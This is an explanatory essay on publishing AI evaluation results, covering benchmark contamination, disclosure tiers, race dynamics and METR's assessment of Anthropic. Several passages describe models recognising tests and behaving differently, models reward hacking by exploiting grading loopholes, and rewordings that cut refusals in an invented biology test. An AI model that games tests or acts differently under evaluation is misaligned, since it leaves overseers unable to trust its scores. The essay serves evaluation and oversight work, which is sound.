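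A better score on a known test can still reflect a better model. The same researchers trained another copy on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. It improved as much on the test with much less data, and it also did better in the audit. Only the audit could distinguish this case from the earlier one. Anthropic wrote the test and could have trained toward it in secret, but publication let every other developer do the same.

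Researchers have found a similar pattern in programming. MaxxBench slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a public test, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models had learned the familiar tasks better than the underlying skill, although the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

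### Models recognize a test and behave differently

Kimi K3.1 also shows how information about a test can change what a model does. Terminal-Bench grades computer tasks with checks that the model can't see. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in those checks in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. In a later replication, researchers asked the Pro version for a harmony in the style of Bach but set no limits on how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden check used.

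Safety researchers worry most about a model that behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The score is how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

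These results set a rough upper limit on how often models recognize a test, since a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise. They don't show how much publication contributes to this, because a secret test can look just as artificial as a public one.

Recognition doesn't always change behavior either. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo Research test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might stop its release. The model showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in versions without that threat, but it still answered correctly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two settings, and another in which models that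 mentioned being tested behaved much as usual.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. An evaluator should at least distinguish whether a model recognizes a test from whether it acts on that recognition. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how detectable a test is alongside its results, and their software works with any test written for Inspect. Evaluators can also note whether a model's training data predates the test's publication. Kutasov and colleagues tested models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios, so the models' pretraining data could not have described them.

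### Accurate scores can give false assurance

A model can get a low score because the evaluator didn't try hard enough. UK AISI tested models on simulated computer networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. In such cases, OpenAI advises evaluators to describe the score as a lower bound.

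On a saturated benchmark, most models score close to the maximum. A new model may be much more capable than last year's and still score only one point higher, so a dashboard would show almost no change. Contamination can make this worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak because people copy them more widely, which leaves most of the useful information in a small number of hard questions that models have not seen.

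Biology tests had already reached this point in 2025, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI of what eight AI companies had published. The companies most often used three public benchmarks, two of which were largely saturated. Ho and Berg thought a low score on such tests would be a good sign, but a high score was hard to interpret because the questions leave out much of the real work. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, treat failure on a test as weak evidence. The two views are compatible if a low score is reassuring only when the evaluator has made a serious effort to raise it.

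Most of the other biology tests were too opaque to judge. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the company said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. That implies a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy prevents misuse, but they doubt it explains omissions like this one, because the missing details would hardly help anyone build a weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on its ASL-3 safeguards.

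Publishing results only from before the developer added safeguards, or only from after, can also mislead readers. In the invented biology test, the 62% score with safeguards off could make a well-protected model look unsafe if it were published alone. The 190 refusals out of 200 would not show what somebody could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group FAR.AI, demonstrated this with four models from 2024. The researchers estimated each model's underlying knowledge of hazardous chemistry with multiple-choice questions, which the models rarely refused. They then asked 39 openly dangerous questions and counted how often each model complied.

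| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the first column alone, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look equally safe in the second alone. A reader who sees both columns and considers 60% an unacceptable level of knowledge can tell that GPT-4o needed better safeguards. For o1, OpenAI's priority would have been to prevent theft and to look for ways around the safeguards. The test has only 39 questions, so a rate of 10–15% is four to six answers, and the last three models may well differ.

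Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate matters even if the model can't do anything dangerous, because it shows whether the safeguards would work on the next, more capable model. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so it may not matter whether a harmless model refuses. They also treat both kinds of result as lower bounds on the danger, since attackers may find methods that the evaluators missed.

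### Nobody can check a hidden test, but a public one wears out

Keeping test problems secret would slow contamination, but it would also hide mistakes. Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the whole test. Some graders rejected working programs for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. If the problems had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that scores were leveling off at around 80%, and might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

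Transcripts matter because a score alone doesn't show whether a model succeeded by exploiting a loophole. METR's first analysis suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a loophole.

Several remedies preserve some openness without exposing the whole test:

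- **Held-out items.** The evaluator keeps some questions private and bases the main score on them. Writing original questions is expensive, and outsiders have to trust that the private ones are sound. Testing a model on its developer's servers also means sending the questions there, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them or train on them.
- **Rotating items.** Replacing old questions limits how long any one of them can distort a score. But *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) points out that new questions are costly and leak in turn after release. They may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so some questions should stay from year to year to keep scores comparable.
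- **Marker strings.** A unique sequence of characters in each test file lets developers find and remove the file before training. This costs almost nothing but depends on developers using the filter, and it fails when someone copies a question without the marker. OpenAI recommends password protection as well.
- **A random sample with transcripts.** Outsiders can check the questions, grading and replies without seeing the whole test. They will probably miss rare mistakes, and the published questions may leak.
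- **A trusted third party.** An outside body holds the full test and reports whether it is sound. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive methods and results to government institutes, which would publish summaries. Readers then depend on the institute's competence and independence, and a summary can leave out a lot. Ho and Berg found outside biology evaluations that did not even name the models.

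*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. The audit trail would let readers see how much a ranking depends on suspect questions, though it wouldn't repair a test whose questions have all leaked.

### Work out when to retire the public items

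Suppose an evaluator has a 400-item test and publishes 40 randomly chosen items, with transcripts, each year. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing poor work. If 10% of the test's items were flawed, the sample would contain four flawed items on average, with only about a 1% chance of containing none. If just four of the 400 were flawed, the sample would probably miss them all.

The following year, a new model gets 34 of the 40 published items right (85%) and 226 of the 360 held-out items (62.8%). The gap is 22.2 percentage points. To find out whether luck could explain it, the evaluator calculates the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that random variation would produce:

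standard error = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of all 400 items that the model got right (65%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of published and held-out items. The standard error is 7.9 points. Chance alone would put the published score ahead by at least 1.96 standard errors, or 15.6 points, only about one time in 40. The observed gap is well above that, so the evaluator should retire the public items and stop accepting scores on them as evidence.

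The threshold falls as the number of published items grows. The table assumes that the model still gets 65% of all items right.

| Published | Held out | Standard error, in points | Gap that should retire the public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| 80 | 320 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 120 | 280 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 4.8 | 9.3 |

A gap of 11 points would be inconclusive in the first year but enough to retire the set in the third. An evaluator may reasonably retire it sooner, because losing a sound set does little harm when the main score comes from held-out items and 40 more items will appear next year. Retiring the set once the gap reaches one standard error would raise the chance of a false alarm to about one in six.

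The comparison works only if the published and held-out items were equally hard to begin with. The evaluator can check this with an older model trained before publication. If that model also does ten points better on the published items, those items are probably easier. An evaluator who excludes hazardous items from the draw should compare the published items only with held-out items that could have been drawn. Items published after a model's training data was collected don't belong in the published group for that model.

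*CleanScore* (2026) offers another check, which compares each public question with independently written versions that need the same reasoning and answer. It reports an uncertainty range and guards against drawing conclusions from too few items. Because the new versions may differ in difficulty, the method separates conclusions supported by the scores alone from those that also assume equal difficulty.

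Publishing 40 items a year also uses up the held-out items. The 95% margin of error on the held-out score is about 5 points with 360 items, 7 with 200 and 15 with the last 40. Keeping 360 in reserve means writing 40 new items each year, which would cost $20,000 a year at $500 an item.

Comparing scores on published and held-out items mainly detects memorization. If a developer trains on thousands of similar problems, or the model recognizes the format, both scores may rise and leave no gap. The evaluator therefore also needs a smaller test of the same ability in a different format. If a model gains 20 points on the 400 items but only two on the second test, most of the 20-point gain is probably specific to the first test.

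## Check whether the data will speed up competition between developers

An evaluation result can cause harm even if every reader means well and understands it correctly. A developer that reads an accurate report about a rival may copy what the rival did, or skip precautions to catch up. Good results can also attract investment, which pays for more training.

Investors read evaluation results and reports about AI risk. Venture capitalists have cited METR's time-horizon graph, and the financial news service Benzinga, in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), reported Anthropic's view that AI was making its research significantly faster. But investors also see sales figures. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth like that already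 attracts investment, so one more benchmark score probably adds little. A result that changes what people expect AI to do soon could add more.

### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

It is hard to observe how much risk a developer accepts because of a rival, so researchers have studied the question with game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

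The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker skills by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With n teams, the answer depends on what they know (s can never exceed 1):

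- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take the biggest risks, but they rarely win.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

For example, suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader can only prevent this by cutting its safety to 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the second team would mind losing less, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.6.

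The table applies the paper's formulas to example values. When µ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Disaster risk: no knowledge | Disaster risk: own capability only | Disaster risk: everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
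| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but evaluators can't restore that ignorance because developers test their own models. Publishing a result moves developers, at most, from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. In the first row, that change raises the risk of disaster by about eight percentage points, while in the third, where enmity is lower, it reduces the risk by 14. With five bitter rivals, it changes the risk by less than one point. The number of teams and how much they mind losing can matter more than what they know about each other.

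Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. Their model leaves out everyone else who might read a published result, such as governments and customers, so it covers one possible harm of publishing and none of the benefits.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In practice, the most capable team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model to allow for luck. It gives an example from the race for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union was behind, but its scientists had already discovered that graphite could slow neutrons. They failed to apply the discovery to their own program, and Enrico Fermi was the first to use it.

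The new model has a setting for how decisive the race is. At zero, every team has the same chance of winning whatever it does. As the setting rises, a small lead becomes more likely to win the race. In an invented example, two equally matched teams have an enmity of 1, and one considers cutting corners, which would mean a 10% chance of disaster if it won. If it stays safe, it wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. If cutting corners raises its chance of winning only to 52%, doing so is worth 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.47, so the team stays safe. In a more decisive race, where cutting corners raises the chance to 90%, doing so is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the team cuts corners.

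Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races that are not very decisive are safe whatever the teams know. As a race becomes more decisive, it is at first most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, since a team may wrongly believe that it is behind. Public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. Publishing capabilities can lead teams to relax if it reveals a wide gap, or to take more risks if it reveals a narrow one.

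In the new model, losing teams can also contribute to the danger. Weaker teams become more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But every team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave safety to others. This second effect is stronger, so overall risk rises.

The researchers pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, which the 2013 model did not predict. They also warned against relying too much on any single model, including their own. An evaluator could still use their model to consider how decisive the race is. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a developer with a small lead might use its better AI systems to extend that lead, which would make the race more decisive. Publishing how close the leaders are would then be riskier than it was in 2023.

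### Christiano's case for sharing results

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, argued that sharing information about what AI models can do significantly reduces risk, even though it may also increase investment in AI. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) at the request of ARC Evals, the project that later became METR. ARC Evals had just described tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or the details of the agents it built from them, which use the models to carry out tasks in many steps. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more of this material. He had helped start the project, but said he did so because he already believed in measuring capabilities.

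Christiano expected better information to reduce risk because people who underestimate AI prepare badly. A developer that thinks its model is weak may not protect it from theft, and even a careful one may wrongly assume that the model can't recognize a test. Governments respond largely to what AI can do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent".

Publishing would also speed up AI by encouraging investment and giving researchers ideas, but he thought this effect would be smaller, for several reasons. People who work with language models every day already know their strengths and weaknesses, so outsiders learn more from a published evaluation than they do. The developers pushing hardest were already running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not help them much. He also doubted that new techniques depended on publication,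 because within two months of GPT-3's release several people had independently discovered how to get better answers from it by having it write out its reasoning.

His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides. He also rejected secrecy as the safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could lead to catastrophe too.

### The value of a day

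Christiano also questioned how bad it is to speed up AI agents. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models and far less in agents. If nobody worked on agents, the easy improvements would pile up, and progress would be very fast once investors became interested. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day would slow it by half a day later.

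He valued the later time more highly, because researchers would then be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. His estimate was that a day at that stage is worth about two days now, and perhaps many more. If r is the time returned later and v is the value of a later day, the net effect of speeding up by one day is:

net effect = rv − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero, so the trade breaks even. Christiano was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9. The table also includes some less favorable cases.

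| Case | Days returned later (r) | Value of a later day (v) | Net effect, in days at today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's central guess | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Top of his range | 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Bottom of his range | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Hypothetical: little time returned | 0.1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Hypothetical: little time returned, and later days no more valuable | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |

By late 2026 the central guess looks too optimistic. Christiano noted that r should be high for neglected kinds of research and low, or even negative, for those already attracting heavy investment. Research on agents used to be neglected but now attracts heavy investment. According to Benzinga, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products. If each day lost now gains back only a tenth of a day later, a later day has to be worth ten days now to break even.

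Days gained later may not be worth that much, because the period Christiano was saving time for may have begun. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Time gained after a takeover would be worth nothing.

Another of Christiano's assumptions has failed. In 2023 he thought agents might become about as useful as people before models began serious reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how people grade them. He expected agents to take steps that a human would approve of, with no need for a measurable goal that they could game. Instead, developers reward models for high scores, and he warned in Toronto that models are learning to game the grading. METR had already found GPT-5.4 exploiting loopholes in its tests. His argument that agents are an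 unusually safe way to build powerful AI is therefore much weaker, and so is his reason for being relaxed about speeding them up.

This doesn't refute his main argument for publishing, because more accurate information is also more valuable when the danger is greater. Suppose that allowing for returned time had reduced his estimate of the harm by 80%. Without that allowance, the harm would be five times as large, and the benefits would be one to two times the harm instead of five to ten times. Sharing would still look worthwhile on average, but an evaluator could no longer assume that every item was worth sharing.

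His claim that outsiders learn more than developers do has held up better. The best recent evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

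*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". It included measurements from different stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

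METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If, for example, it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterward, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
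|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Brinsa says that the confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, and faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to other work.

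METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

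### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that most informed METR's judgment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

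Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reported by the Associated Press and cited by Brinsa, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders would struggle to tell which one drove the redactions, because a company would remove much the same information whether it wanted to protect the public from a faster race or to keep its lead.

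METR did not endorse the reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed facts that help readers decide how much to rely on it. Before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

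Publishing everything would have let other experts argue about how to interpret the redacted evidence, though it would not have settled the matter. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models then posed very little risk of automating research, but found its published evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Outsiders cannot check the hidden part of the November assessment for similar mistakes.

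Anthropic also left out information that would have been of little use to a rival. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the version it gave METR privately, Anthropic wrote that the speed might plausibly have more than doubled, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the figures there, according to Brinsa. Knowing that the estimate was close to two would be unlikely to help another company train a better model. The difference was important to the public because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

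Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. The review describes all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further and concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

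### What readers can still check

Readers can compare METR's conclusion with results from models they can use. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support a different explanation, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, but this doesn't fit once the internal models' scores are included. Readers can therefore see how much the conclusion depends on those scores, but they can't test the internal models themselves.

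METR has since published more evidence that others can examine. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Such tests can show whether models are getting better at the work, but not how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused, because that also depends on how the company uses its models, how many people it has hired and which ideas they had. Readers have to take the 80% estimate on trust more than any other part of the assessment.

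They can still check it against other figures. Cotra reasoned that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cotra's figure comes from a simple model and the polls recorded staff members' impressions.

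The public version still changed some informed people's minds. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because six weeks earlier an Anthropic system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These reactions support Christiano's view that outsiders have the most to learn. They also suggest an independent estimate can persuade people who overlooked or discounted the developer's own.

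### Estimate how much time a rival would save

Rivals presumably read the assessment too and learned that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, probably with the help of AI. That may encourage them to try the same. But they could have discovered this using their own models and staff, and the published figure doesn't include a method. Details of bottlenecks could be much more useful, because a rival might use them to decide where to put its best researchers.

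An evaluator can make a rough estimate of this difference. In the invented biology test, a particular set-up raised the model's score from 48% to 62%. Suppose that publishing the set-up would save two weeks for a rival's agent team, which does 1% of the company's research. If every part of the research matters equally, the company gains 14 × 0.01 = 0.14 days, or a little over three hours. A report on training bottlenecks that let the rival avoid two weeks of failed work across the whole company would save 14 days, a hundred times as much. The estimate for the set-up would be too low if the agent team's work were holding up the rest of the research, so the evaluator should ask someone who knows how such companies work.

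The evaluator should count only the time that publication itself would save a rival. A rival can already run most tests on a released model, so publishing the score saves it very little. A score for an unreleased model contains nothing to copy, but it may reveal how close the competition is and lead the rival to take more risks. Safeguard results are the easiest to justify publishing. Cotra says developers try to copy better safeguards from each other's reports, and a rival that does so becomes safer without necessarily becoming faster.

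## Choose who sees each item, in what detail and when

An evaluator with a worrying result can publish part of it, share it privately or delay publication. In the invented biology test, one style of rewording cut the model's refusals from 190 to 60 out of 200. The evaluator could report that some rewordings defeat the safeguards without identifying the style. It could describe the style only to the developer and a government institute, or wait for a fix and then publish everything. It could also announce that it has found a serious weakness without saying how it works.

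An evaluator can combine these options, for example by telling the developer everything today, warning the public next week and publishing the method in three months. Each option has drawbacks. A vague report is harder for outsiders to check, and a small audience is less likely to notice a mistake. Delay can leave people exposed to harm when they might have protected themselves, while an announcement without details may alarm them without telling them what to do.

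### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed an audience, or disclosure tier, for each kind of information from a biology evaluation. Tier 1 is the public. Tier 2 is trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Tier 3 is mainly the people responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency. For some kinds of information, the tier may depend on the result.

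| Information | Tier | What evaluators should share with that audience |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1 | What the evaluation investigates |
| Scientific domain | 1 | Biology, and perhaps a broad branch such as virology |
| High-level methods | 1 | The type of test and, for a benchmark, one example question without hazardous details |
| Methods of public benchmarks | 1 | Everything |
| Participants | 1 | Their expertise in biology and experience with AI |
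| Models tested* | 1 | Names, without drawing attention to unusually vulnerable models |
| Task examples* | 1 | Harmless examples |
| Analysis method* | 1 | How the evaluator calculated the results |
| Main findings* | 1 | Accuracy, human performance, and the level of risk with and without safeguards |
| Results on public benchmarks | 1 | Everything |
| Limitations | 1 | Problems such as small samples or biased data |
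| Full threat models* | 2 | Detailed accounts of how someone could cause harm |
| In-depth methods | 2 | The detailed design, including sensitive or proprietary material |
| Detailed interpretation* | 2 | What the results imply about real-world risk |
| Model enhancements* | 2 | The tools, extra training and other elicitation methods |
| Specific vulnerabilities* | 3 | How to exploit a particular model |
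| Training data | 3 | The data that made a model better at a biology benchmark |
| Private datasets | 3 | Unpublished test material |

Most of the asterisks allow an evaluator to share less than usual. A task example that contains hazardous information moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2 or 3, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a finding that points to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed the weakness. Some information can be shared more widely than usual. For instance, an evaluator may tell trusted networks that a model is exploitable, as long as it doesn't identify the model or the method.

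The guidance is unclear about naming a vulnerable model that people can already use. One passage favors naming it, because outside security experts could then help. Another advises against naming the tested models if the results show that one of them has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator could resolve this by asking whether outsiders could help. They often can if they run the model themselves, but only the developer can repair a model that runs on the developer's servers.

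Evaluators may share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. Relying on the time limit alone is risky, because a weakness that still works after a year is no safer to publish unless attackers have already found it or almost nobody uses the model anymore. The time limit is still useful for putting pressure on the developer. When it expires, the evaluator could report that the developer has left a serious weakness unfixed for a year, but keep the attack method private.

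Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted evaluators to publish the details of elicitation, but there was too little agreement to put them in Tier 1. Publishing them helps other scientists reproduce a result but also shows malicious users how to get more out of a model. The Forum suggests evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent or a general principle, such as giving the model tools, and share the rest with a smaller audience. In the invented test, the public report could say that 80 hours of work and a set of search tools raised the score from 48% to 62%. Readers would know that the evaluator had made a serious effort, though they wouldn't have enough detail to repeat the work.

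### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Some experts argue that evaluators should be more open about everything when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The evidence for such a claim is usually less hazardous, since a record of failed attempts gives attackers little to copy. It is also harder to judge, because failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. An evaluator can show a single success to one trusted expert, but outsiders need to see the methods and the failures before they can rely on a claim of inability.

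Wrongly claiming that a model can't do something dangerous is also likely to do more damage than wrongly claiming that it can, because a developer that believes its model is harmless may release it without safeguards. The opposite mistake leads the developer to waste money on safeguards and annoy legitimate users.

If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to tell the public little more than the overall level of risk. Even when evaluators conclude that a model can't do something dangerous, they can't publish everything, because a hazardous test question is still hazardous when the model gets it wrong. A set-up that almost got this model to succeed may also work on the next one.

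### Developers wrote the tiers

The tiers reflect preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies. Evaluators would be criticizing these companies' models, and some of the guidance suits the companies. If the public can't hear about a weakness until it is fixed, the developer largely controls when the public finds out, and the 12-month limit is only an example. The Forum gives both commercial and biological reasons for keeping training data private. Its examples of trusted recipients include other developers and suppliers, but not journalists or groups that represent the public.

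Tier 1 still includes information that some developers have not published, such as human performance, which Google DeepMind left out of its 2025 biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder can therefore treat Tier 1 as a minimum. Member companies will find it hard to argue that this information is too dangerous to publish when their own industry body has said it is generally safe.

### What governments should tell each other

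The Forum includes "relevant government agencies" among its trusted recipients but doesn't say which countries they could belong to. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. For any item that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security.

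If both answers are no, the institutes should share the item by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a particular ally. They should decide case by case on the remaining items, where at least one answer is unclear.

| Share by default | Gray area | Keep from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute | Preliminary research | Pre-release test results, before release |
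| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Pre-release test results, after release | Access to unreleased models |
| Evaluation software, such as Inspect | Results of tests on released models | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and forecasts | Model weights and other proprietary information |

Pre-release results move into the gray area on the day the model comes out, because they are then less valuable to the developer's rivals. If an institute shared them earlier, companies that cooperate voluntarily might stop. Thurnherr notes that this risk would matter less if governments could compel companies to provide information.

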